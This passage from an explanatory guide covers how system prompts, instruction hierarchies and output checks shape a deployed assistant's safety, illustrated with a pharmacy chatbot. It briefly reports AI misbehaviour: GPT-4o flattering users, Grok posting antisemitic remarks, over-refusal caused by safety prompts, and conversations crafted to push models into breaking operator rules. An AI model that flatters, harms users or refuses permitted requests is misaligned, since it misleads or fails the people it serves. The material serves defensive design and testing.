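The pharmacy could make this mistake for ordinary business reasons. If its pharmacists complained about too many calls, a manager might add "Answer questions yourself whenever you can" to the prompt. More conversations would then end without a call, and any test score based on that share would improve. The pharmacy would notice the damage only if its test set included questions for which a referral is the only right answer, such as one from a pregnant customer.

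### The same model with and without a prompt

Anthropic's 2026 safety reports contain some of the most detailed public figures on the effects of a system prompt. The company runs many of its tests twice, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the claude.ai prompt or a near-final version of it. Both runs omit the filters and monitoring used in its products, so the prompt should account for most of the difference in results.

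Anthropic wrote the prompt and designed these tests, and it used Claude models to play the user in the longer conversations and to grade the political answers. It also revises the prompt after reading test conversations. If it then uses the same scenarios to calculate the published score, that score will overstate how well the prompt works in new conversations.

The figures in the table come from three sources. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are from Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that summarizes the company's safety tests. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and most of those for Claude Sonnet 5 are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, published in June. The rest, including Sonnet 5's election scores, are from the card for Fable 5.1. The figures after ± are margins of error, where the company gives them.

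| What the test counts | Claude model | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects | Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Political answers that acknowledge other viewpoints | Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |
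| Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm | Sonnet 5 | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| Appropriate conversations on child safety | Sonnet 5 | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 92% ± 3 | 85% ± 4 |
| Appropriate conversations about elections | Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 91% ± 4 | 87% ± 4 |
| | Fable 5 | 88% ± 6 | 93% ± 5 |

The claude.ai prompt directs the model to engage even-handedly across political viewpoints, and Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views much more often with it than without it. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, gained far less, rising from 45.7% to 52.9%. Sonnet 5.5 was slightly worse than Sonnet 5 without the prompt but better with it, so an operator who compared them without a prompt would have picked the wrong model for this purpose. Even with the prompt, Sonnet 5.5 failed to acknowledge other views in about 40% of cases.

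The gains are largest in mental health. Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately throughout 63% of the longer conversations about suicide and self-harm without a prompt and 90% with one. Anthropic also describes two faults that the prompt mitigated. In tests with single requests, the model without a prompt sometimes suggested potentially harmful substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes. In other tests, a user mentioned a distressing event early on, such as losing a job, and later asked for information that could relate to a method of suicide. Sonnet 5 recognised the risk about as often as its predecessor but was less consistent in acting on it later in the conversation.

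The prompt was less effective against a third problem. Sonnet 5 increasingly attached a diagnosis, usually depression, to people who had not mentioned one. By September, Fable 5.1's prompt included a detailed rule against this that specifically names depression, but Anthropic gives no figure for the rule's effect.

For single requests, the prompt cut Sonnet 5's harmful replies by about three-quarters but raised its refusals of acceptable requests to more than two and a half times the earlier rate. Which change matters more depends on who uses the system. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages on sensitive subjects are harmful requests. At Sonnet 5's rates, the prompt would prevent two or three harmful replies and cause about 94 more refusals of acceptable requests. An operator might accept this if a harmful reply could kill someone, but a pharmacy exists to answer sensitive questions, and a customer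 who gets no answer about an overdose may also be harmed.

Without a prompt, some of Sonnet 5's problems involved a subject close to the pharmacy's. The system card attributes the model's lower score on harmful requests mainly to questions about illegal drugs, where its harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. The prompt largely corrected this.

In the election tests, a simulated user tries over several messages to get help that breaks Anthropic's rules, such as false information about how to vote. Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately in 93% of conversations without the prompt and 87% with it. This six-point drop could be chance. Anthropic gives no margin of error for these two scores, but the margins for other models on this test are around five points, which would put the margin for the difference between two scores at about seven (√(5² + 5²)).

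But the prompt doesn't appear to help here either. Of six models with published scores both with and without the prompt, four scored lower with it, one scored the same and only Fable 5 scored higher. This may be because Anthropic also uses its prompts to encourage the model to present the best case for political positions, which could make it slightly more willing to help in a conversation that turns out to be about deception. Training made more difference, and the newer Haiku 5.5 reached 99% without any system prompt.

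Sonnet 4.6's child safety score fell from 92% to 85% with the prompt, which is better evidence that a prompt can do harm. The margins of error, three and four points, combine to five, so a drop of seven is unlikely to be chance. Sonnet 5 improved by eight points in the same comparison. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5, it found that the claude.ai prompt sometimes made the model more permissive with fiction and creative writing, which may have contributed to the older model's decline. An operator can't assume that a prompt full of safety rules will raise every safety score.

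These results don't show how well a short pharmacy prompt would work. The claude.ai prompt is much longer, and the company that trained the model wrote it. The simulated users in the longer tests also try to steer the model towards harm, whereas most pharmacy customers want an answer.

### Choosing the adjustment automatically

A prompt revised by hand is the same for every conversation. *SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) instead describes a system that changes the prompt while it is answering. The model writes a reply, and a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores it for quality and safety. If the scores are too low, the system alters the prompt and the model tries again, until a reply passes or the attempts run out.

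The system can alter the prompt in eleven ways, which differ mainly in how they use earlier attempts. One pastes in the raw history, some add a summary, and others select the best and worst replies. A component trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) chooses a method using the predicted type of harm, the scores so far and how well each method has worked before.

The researchers combine quality q and safety s, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

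```
score = q^6 × s^4
```

Multiplying the two prevents a reply's fluency from making up for the danger it poses. During training, the component also gets no reward for a reply that falls below a minimum on any critical safety measure, such as toxicity.

The most useful finding for an operator is that the performance of a fixed strategy depended on the model. For comparison, the researchers applied each of the eleven methods on its own to four small models. The AI-enhanced method scored 0.869 on BlackSheep but only 0.497 on DialoGPT. The best method also differed from model to model. Pasting in the raw history tied for first on BlackSheep, while the minimal method did best on DialoGPT.

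The high powers in the formula exaggerate these gaps. If quality and safety were equal in every reply, a score of 0.869 would correspond to about 0.99 on each, and 0.497 to about 0.93. The difference is real, but it does not mean that AI-enhanced worked only half as well on DialoGPT.

Choosing the method automatically gave an average score of 0.818 across the four models, compared with 0.305 without any safeguard. Orme and colleagues present this as a consistent advantage over fixed strategies, but the evidence is weak. The best fixed strategy averaged 0.807, and a lead of 0.011 means little when SafeCtrl-RL's scores on the four models in a second experiment, with a smaller sample of prompts, differed from those in the first by 0.07 to 0.11. On BlackSheep, nine of the eleven fixed strategies beat SafeCtrl-RL. It was more clearly faster, needing about 3.7 rounds per reply while most fixed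 strategies needed between 4.5 and 5.2.

All four models were tiny by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and two lacked the usual safety restrictions. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how the method would work on models with thorough safety training. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, where a prompt also helped one model much more than the other. Operators can also search for a good combination of prompt and filter before launch, so they don't have to rewrite the prompt while a customer waits.

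With SafeCtrl-RL, pharmacy customers who asked difficult questions would wait through nearly four rounds of writing and scoring. The pharmacy would also need a different way of scoring, because Orme and colleagues' safety score covers categories such as violence, hate, self-harm and privacy violations. A friendly reply that approves a second dose of paracetamol could therefore pass on the first attempt.

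## Where prompt instructions stop working

Every rule in the pharmacy's prompt could pass a test on its own and still fail in use. The assistant has to follow all the rules at once, with customers who may want something the rules forbid, in conversations that may last dozens of messages. The prompt or the model can also change after testing.

### Many rules at once

In early 2025, leading models could not reliably follow a list of 20 rules. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring a particular text under a particular condition. They sent messages that met those conditions and checked the replies with a simple program. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and the other models followed a few rules reasonably well, but pass rates approached zero as the number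 of rules grew. The test was otherwise easy, since the rules didn't conflict with the user's messages, nobody tried to trick the model, and the conversations were short.

Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts from two public websites. The prompts averaged 5.1 rules that a reply could clearly follow or break, while the pharmacy's draft has about ten.

Part of the decline occurs because each added rule is another chance to fail, just as each added reply is. If a model followed each rule in 98% of replies, independently of the others, it would follow all of its rules in 82% of replies when given ten and 67% when given twenty.

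In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules and used programs to check every reply. With eight rules, a model that followed each one about 41% of the time followed all eight 5.7% of the time. If the failures were independent, that figure would be below 0.1%, so they must cluster in some replies. Once there were seven rules, even the strongest model followed all of them less than half the time.

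Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, got much better results at similar numbers. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. This table gives the share of essays that kept every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
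|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The gap between the two studies suggests that the number of rules a model can reliably follow depends heavily on how hard the rules are, so an operator can't look up a safe number.

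Eliav's figures also show that adding rules makes the existing ones harder to follow. If Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of ten, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect (0.938⁴). Only 24% were, even though most of the added rules were of the easier kind.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes this to interference between rules. In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. It obeyed the one to write its output as JSON, a data format for software, and in doing so broke four of the others without an error message. Similarly, if a customer names four products, the pharmacy's assistant may leave out a warning to stay within its 100-word limit. The paper tests a remedy in which a language model rewrites the list of instructions, merges duplicates and adds a note on which rule takes priority when two conflict. The pharmacy could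 write such a note by hand: "If you can't fit everything into 100 words, keep the warning."

All of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, whereas most of the pharmacy's rules don't apply in any given conversation. The rule about pregnancy, for example, matters only if the customer is pregnant. *LIFT* (2026) tested a similar case by giving models rules that applied only to certain sections of a document. Rules for other sections had only a mild effect on leading models such as GPT-5.5, but smaller models kept getting worse as those rules accumulated. An operator who chooses a small model to save money therefore has more reason to keep the prompt short.

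Testers can easily miss the problem if they use a language model to grade the replies. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study by Harada and colleagues that gave models up to ten instructions at once. With ten instructions, 65.7% of replies followed them all according to a judge model, but 21.3% did according to a program that checked the same thing.

### When the customer wants something the prompt forbids

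The pharmacy's prompt rules out refunds on hay fever tablets, but a customer asks for one. The model receives both the prompt and the request as text, and no program code gives the prompt precedence. Mu and colleagues point out that models learn this precedence in training, so they can get it wrong by accident as well as under attack.

To measure how often models follow their system prompts, Mu and colleagues wrote 239 test cases by hand, based on 14 real system prompts. Some user messages fitted the prompt and others plainly conflicted with it, but none tried to trick the model. In one case, the prompt told a sales email assistant to stay on that subject, and the user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a television subscription. GPT-4o offered help with sales emails instead, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

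Training on realistic examples helped a good deal. The researchers collected 1,850 system prompts from the two websites and had another model write about ten user messages for each, half of them in conflict with the prompt. Fine-tuning on good replies, together with other conversation data, improved results modestly. Also training the model to prefer the good reply in pairs of good and bad ones improved results greatly on some tests. After both steps, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark in the study. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but developers still use the same basic approach.

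OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own first, then the operator's, then the user's, and finally any text that comes back from tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. Let B be the set of replies still allowed, starting with all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source i. Going down the ranking,

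```
B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i     if at least one reply satisfies both
B_i = B_(i−1)           otherwise
```

If a customer asks the pharmacy assistant to answer in Spanish, it should, because it can do so and still follow the prompt. It should ignore a demand for a refund, since granting one would violate the prompt.

The procedure is too blunt if applied literally. If the customer asks for a refund and the shop's opening hours in one message, no reply satisfies both requests, so the procedure discards the whole message. A good assistant refuses the refund and gives her the opening hours. The ranking also can't settle a clash between two rules in the operator's prompt, because they have the same rank. Guo and colleagues gave a checking model a version of the policy in which the later instruction takes precedence. By that standard, the pharmacy's word limit would override its advice on emergencies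 because the format rules come last.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. They used simple rules, such as including a certain word or never revealing a number, so that a program could grade every reply. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. The average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores rose from 82% to 89% on the handwritten cases by Mu and colleagues, and from 83% to 95% on conversations in which the user's instructions conflicted with the operator's.

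In that last test, the model still resolved one conflict in twenty incorrectly. The conversations came from people who were trying to break earlier OpenAI models, so they were probably harder than a pharmacy's usual conversations, but OpenAI also wrote the test and trained the model.

The training lowered GPT-5-Mini's score on an evaluation of response style, meant to reflect what users prefer, from 0.46 to 0.40. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in everyday chat fell from 71% to 66%. The training included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure, which reduced over-refusal. When Guo and colleagues left those requests out, the model followed the ranking slightly better, but its average helpfulness score on sensitive requests dropped from 77% to 61%.

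This kind of training also depends on which conflicts the examples contain. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, which state what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. If a customer demands 500 words when the prompt allows 100, two constraints conflict. If she asks for a refund, her goal conflicts with the pharmacy's constraint. If the prompt says to translate her message and the message says to write a poem, two goals conflict. Chen and colleagues found no examples of conflicts between goals in OpenAI's and NVIDIA's training sets.

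Researchers built 9,544 examples from text puzzles and trained two small models on them. In one puzzle, the system prompt contains an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks the model to swap the capital and small letters of the system prompt. A correct reply puts the user's request inside the tags without carrying it out. The researchers then tested the models on realistic tasks unlike the puzzles, dividing each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. After training, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Performance on tasks without conflicts changed little.

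An operator that rents a model can't train it this way, but it can include all three types of conflict in its own tests before choosing a model. Repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message may also help, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the training, add-on measures like this improved robustness less and reduced capability more.

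### Long conversations

To apply the pharmacy's revised rule on paracetamol, the assistant must use something a customer mentioned several messages earlier and keep following the rule throughout the conversation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested how well seven models keep a standing rule. Each conversation set one rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued with related questions that encouraged the model to break it. A reply succeeded only if it answered the question and followed the rule.

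Over the first 12 turns, length hardly mattered. Average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. The choice of model mattered far more, with overall scores from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Zhu and Yuan then extended 40 of the scenarios to 50 turns for three models:

| Length of conversation | DeepSeek v4 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | 100% | 96.0% | 54.0% |
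| 20 turns | 100% | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| 30 turns | 97.5% | 87.5% | 40.0% |
| 50 turns | 95.0% | 82.5% | 32.5% |

GPT-5.4's decline in the table looks steady, but it didn't appear in another test in the same paper. That test measured only whether the model kept the rule, and GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50. Some of the decline may therefore come from poorer answers rather than broken rules. Both samples are small. The second test used only 12 scenarios per model, so a single failure lowered a model's score by more than eight points.

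After each failure, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to list its instructions. In 70 of 79 failures, the model could still state the rule it had broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion was almost the same without it, at 27 of 32. If the pharmacy assistant lists its rules perfectly, a tester has therefore learned very little about whether it will follow them.

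The models were particularly weak at counting. At turn 50, the six models in the second test restated every numerical rule correctly but followed only 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved counting something in their own reply. The pharmacy should rely on ordinary software rather than a model to count to 100 words.

Comparisons between other types of rule in this study are less reliable because some of its tables are inconsistent with each other. For example, GPT-5.4 mini has an overall score of 98.4%, but its scores for the five types of rule average 89%.

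Models follow prompt instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, and the decline is steeper when there are several rules. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test that took rules from real conversations and applied them over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one rule, and by more than 38% with several. Deliberate pressure causes more failures. *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 company policies from 30 sectors. Models broke the policies in under 4% of single exchanges and under 8% of ordinary longer conversations, but conversations designed to provoke a breach succeeded for up to 84% of the rules.

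To keep models following their rules, Zhu and Yuan tried a method that repeats the active rule before each reply, restates it in a form that software can check, and lets the model retry up to twice if its reply fails the check. At turn 12, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 54.0% to 78.4% and GPT-5.4's from 96.0% to 99.2%. Repeating the rule provided most of the gain and lengthened the text the model had to process by about 13%.

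A reminder has to stay up to date, though. In 35 further tests, the user changed or cancelled the rule partway through. The models wrongly followed the old rule 26 times when given an outdated reminder, compared with once when given none. Suppose the pharmacy's software noted that a customer takes paracetamol and repeated this before every reply. If she then wrote that she had misread the packet and it was ibuprofen, the assistant might keep giving the wrong warning until the software's note was corrected.

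### Does the wording matter?

Research on older models suggested that trivial changes to a prompt could severely reduce accuracy. Eliav cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters changed accuracy by up to 76 points on some models.

Zhu and Yuan found much less sensitivity to wording. On a subset of 50 scenarios, GPT-5.4 scored 94%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62%. The researchers reworded each rule in three ways and report that this moved the scores by at most 3.6 points. Their table gives slightly different figures. Gemini, whose score shifted most, scored 2.8 points lower with one rewording than with the original, and its best and worst rewordings were 4.4 points apart.

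Newer models probably are less sensitive to rewording, but a steady average can also hide changes that cancel out. Dong and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov also reviews, gave a model credit for a task only if it succeeded on every one of several close variants. By this standard GPT-5, the most robust model they tested, lost 18.3% of its original score, and another model lost 61.8%. Some variants added a distraction or restructured a requirement, so wording doesn't explain the whole loss. Still, the difference between averaging over variants and requiring success on all of them resembles the one between average success and pass^k. An operator who rewords a rule should compare the old and new results question by question.

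No prompt layout is reliably best either. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain lines, as a list with headings and bullets, as prose and as a table. With 40 rules, prose and plain lines worked about equally well for four of the five models, but prose lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance by 18.1 points. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only what looked like fragments of the model checking its own work. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt into the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. General advice about prompt layout is therefore worth little until operators test it on their own models.

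### Rules with more than one reading

The pharmacy's prompt includes a rule that the chain takes no medicines back. It is unclear whether vitamin tablets count as medicines, or whether the rule applies when the shop sold the customer the wrong box. A model can therefore follow the rule and still give an answer that the pharmacy never intended.

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, studied such gaps in Amazon's real return policy, which accepts most products in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. They wrote 40 return requests that the policy could settle in more than one way and paired each with ten simulated customers, making 400 scenarios. Four models handled every scenario as customer-service agents. Possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal and a handover to a human.

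All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. The 4.2% is easy to over-read, because four models have far more ways to disagree than two. Comparisons between pairs, on a sample of 98 scenarios, give a fairer picture:

| Two conversations on the same scenario | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 again | 69.5% |
| Qwen 35B and Qwen 35B again | 46.7% |
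| GPT-5 and GPT-5 again | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-120B again | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen 35B | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 21.1% |

Three of the four models were inconsistent with their own responses more than half the time. This is much more than the usual variation between identical runs, although the simulated customers' messages also varied.

Two people also disagreed substantially when they marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests, so the models are not solely to blame. But a shop can train its staff, hear about disputed cases and settle on a practice, while a model has to handle the same gap anew in every conversation.

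Where the prompt's rules leave gaps, instructions about tone affect decisions. With all four models, agents with a "direct" personality refused refunds most often and "very helpful" ones refused least often. A manager at the pharmacy who adds "be very helpful" to the prompt to improve the agent's manners may also change who gets money back. The customer's personality had a smaller effect, with slightly better outcomes for extraverted and anxious customers and slightly worse ones for agreeable customers.

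The best remedy is to close the gap in the policy. When Borkakoty and colleagues added a definite rule for each ambiguity in 80 scenarios, a language-model judge rated the agents' adherence to the policy 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. An alternative prompt that told the agent how to resolve the case did worse on average, because it sometimes forced an outcome that contradicted the model's own reasoning. The improvement is modest, and the score measures how well the policy supported the agents' decisions, not whether those decisions became more consistent. The pharmacy could easily find its own gaps by running each test question several times and looking for different outcomes. If the answers about vitamins keep changing, the pharmacy has to decide what its policy is before writing it into the prompt.

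### When the prompt or the model changes

The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also suggests that upgrading the model may change a system's behavior even if the prompt stays the same. The two models agreed on only about one in five of these deliberately ambiguous cases, even though the same company made both. An upgrade should change behavior less when the rules are clear.

A change to the prompt can be more sudden. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company changed code that fed into the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

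According to eWeek, one instruction told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and language of users' posts. Matching a user's tone is a common and usually harmless request. A tester who tried it on friendly posts would have seen nothing wrong, but on X it also applied to posts by extremists.

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. That is convenient for the company and probably only half right. The instructions set off the behaviour, but they didn't mention Hitler, and the model had to supply the rest. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated troubles to its training material as well as its instructions, and notes that two months earlier the bot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

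The old instructions got in through code, so anyone who reviewed only the current written prompt would have missed them. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new system prompt. The pharmacy's software also assembles the model's input from several parts, such as the prompt and the day's stock list. The pharmacy should therefore record exactly what the model received, and run the test set after any change to the software or the prompt.

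OpenAI had faced the opposite problem in April 2025, when the training of a new version of GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it released the update on 25 April and edited the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began fully returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was useful because it was quick, but it left the new weights in place, and OpenAI didn't treat it as a sufficient repair. An operator with the same problem can change its prompt just as fast, but it can return to the old model only if the developer still offers it.

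## How a finished reply is checked, replaced or passed on

Even a well-tested prompt only makes bad replies less likely, so the pharmacy also needs software that checks each reply before the customer reads it. The pharmacy must decide how the software will recognise a bad reply and what it will send instead.

### Kinds of check

| Kind of check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern or format rule | The text of the reply | Match or no match |
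| Trained classifier | The reply, often with the user's message | A score for each category of harm |
| Second LLM with written rules | The rules, the conversation and the reply | A verdict, usually with a reason |
| Comparison with sources | The reply and the documents it should agree with | A judgement on whether the documents support it |
| Choice among candidates | Several replies to the same message | One of those replies |

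Ordinary code can count the words in a reply, confirm that any telephone number in it is the pharmacists' number, and search for phrases such as "full refund". It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it matches characters rather than meaning. A rule against "full refund" misses "we'll give you all your money back" and blocks "we can't offer a full refund", which is the correct answer.

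Software can also enforce a format while the model is still writing. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes tools including Outlines, which limits the choice of each token so that the finished text has to fit a set pattern. This guarantees the form of a reply but not its content.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and typically gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags any reply that scores above it. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful replies, but also more acceptable ones. Ramnauth and colleagues name OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples, and point out that such classifiers cover only a fixed list of categories and the kinds of example people have labelled. As with Microsoft's filter, the usual categories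 don't cover a wrong answer about paracetamol. The pharmacy could train its own classifier, but it would first need a large collection of dangerous replies about medicines.

An operator can also treat near misses differently from serious failures. The Grounded Observer, a system by Ramnauth and colleagues, does this by giving each rule its own tolerance. In one of their examples, a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05, the system still sends a reply that scores 0.47 but rejects one that scores 0.21. With a tolerance of 0.01, it rejects both.

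Mathematically, a tolerance of 0.05 just lowers the threshold to 0.45, but it lets the system send a reply that falls slightly short of the original threshold and still instruct the model to improve next time. The pharmacy might allow a wide tolerance for tone and none for the paracetamol warning.

A second LLM can check a reply against rules in plain language, so the pharmacy can describe a dangerous answer without training a model. But the second LLM's verdicts can vary, as Larsen found, and it may lack a fact that the assistant also lacks, such as that a certain powder contains paracetamol. It will then approve the assistant's mistake, so it needs the table of ingredients as well as the rules.

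Comparing a reply with source documents catches statements that the documents contradict or don't support. It might have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake, which contradicted the airline's website. The check fails if the documents are wrong or the software retrieves the wrong ones. It can also miss a dangerous omission. If the assistant repeats the packet's instruction to take one sachet every four hours, the document fully supports the reply, but the customer who already takes paracetamol gets no warning.

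Generating several replies and choosing one reduces random errors. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves the powder in one reply out of 50. If the software generates three independent replies and uses the majority answer, the wrong answer wins only about once in 850 times. But if the assistant makes the mistake every time, all three replies agree and the vote doesn't catch it. Ramnauth and colleagues likewise note that consistent answers are not necessarily true when they discuss SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples several answers and treats disagreement as a sign that the model is making things up.

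A vote also requires software that can tell which replies agree, which is easy for yes-or-no answers but hard for free text. The usual alternative is to score every candidate and send the one with the highest score. The operator still needs to set a minimum score, because all the candidates may be dangerous.

The result of any check depends on how much of the conversation it covers. "The hot lemon powder is good for a blocked nose" looks harmless unless the check also receives the customer's first message, in which he mentioned paracetamol. Ramnauth and colleagues give a more serious example. A user writes that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the assistant sympathises and suggests getting some rest. The reply is polite and doesn't mention self-harm, so a check of the reply alone may well pass it.

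### A check that reads a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that judge text against written rules. The operator supplies a policy along with the text, and the model reasons about the policy before classifying the text. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

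The policy is itself a prompt, so it needs the same kind of testing and revision as the assistant's own prompt. A first attempt at the pharmacy might go wrong like this:

```
POLICY (first draft)
Flag any reply about taking two products that contain paracetamol.

POLICY (revised)
Flag a reply that suggests or approves a product containing paracetamol
to a customer who is already taking paracetamol.
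Do not flag a reply that tells the customer not to take both.
Do not flag a reply that only asks which product she means.
```

The first draft would block the warning that the pharmacy wants customers to get. The revised version lets the warning through, but it doesn't specify whether "Yes, we have plenty" counts as approving the powder when a customer who takes paracetamol asks if it is in stock. A judge model may decide this differently from one conversation to the next, so a pharmacist has to decide and write the answer into the policy.

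To test the policy, the pharmacy needs replies that a pharmacist has already marked as good or bad. A reasonably good assistant produces bad replies too rarely to supply them, so someone has to write dangerous replies on purpose, including subtle ones, and confirm that the judge flags them. The pharmacy should also repeat the test whenever it changes the judge model, as it would after changing the assistant's model.

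### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to send a fallback reply, but no single text suits every situation. A pharmacist's telephone number is a reasonable answer to a difficult question about cold powders, but it could delay emergency treatment for someone who has swallowed too many tablets. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest a library of fallbacks, each with conditions for its use. They also warn that a reply that doesn't reflect the urgency of a situation can seem dismissive and make an anxious person feel worse. They argue this without measuring the effect, but it is a good reason to write fallbacks for particular situations.

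The software can also discard the reply and have the model write a new one. It can resend the same request or add the reason for the flag to the model's instructions, as the Grounded Observer does. Resending the request works well against occasional errors. If one reply in 50 is bad, two independent attempts will both be bad only once in 2,500 times.

One reason to limit retries is that they can do harm when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the assistant always approves a certain dangerous powder and the check misses one bad reply in ten. With a single attempt, the customer has a 10% chance of getting the bad reply. With up to three attempts, the chance rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³) if the check's misses are independent, because the check could miss the bad reply on any attempt.

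A limit also prevents endless loops. Sometimes no reply can pass every check, for example when the necessary warnings don't fit into 100 words.

Rewriting keeps most of the reply and changes only the faulty part. Ordinary code can replace a wrong telephone number safely. If a language model does the rewriting, the result is newly generated text, so the software has to check it like any other reply.

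The operator can also add a notice or hand the conversation to a person. Put together, the pharmacy's procedure might look like this:

```
feedback = none
reason   = none

for attempt = 1 to 2:
    reply  = generate(system prompt, conversation, feedback)
    result = check(conversation, reply)

    if result is "pass":
        send reply
        stop
    if result is missing or late:
        reason = "not checked"
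        leave the loop

    reason   = reason for the flag
    feedback = "Your last draft failed because: " + reason

send the fallback reply that fits the reason and the conversation
offer a pharmacist if one is on duty
```

Unlike Microsoft's filter, this procedure treats a missing result as a failure.

Suppose the assistant first drafts this answer to the question about paracetamol and the cold powder: "Yes, that's fine, just follow the packet." After the draft is flagged, the assistant writes: "Don't take both. The powder also contains paracetamol, so you could go over the safe daily dose. Our pharmacists can suggest something without it."

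| Check | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 100 words | Pass | Pass |
| General classifier for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | Pass | Pass |
| Judge model with the pharmacy's policy and table of ingredients | Flag: approves a second product containing paracetamol | Pass |

The customer sees only the second draft, after a slightly longer wait. If that draft had also failed, she would have received a fallback such as "Please don't take the second medicine until you have spoken to one of our pharmacists", with the telephone number. This wording is safer than "Please ask one of our pharmacists about this", because a customer with both packets in front of her might take the powder while she waits for someone to answer.

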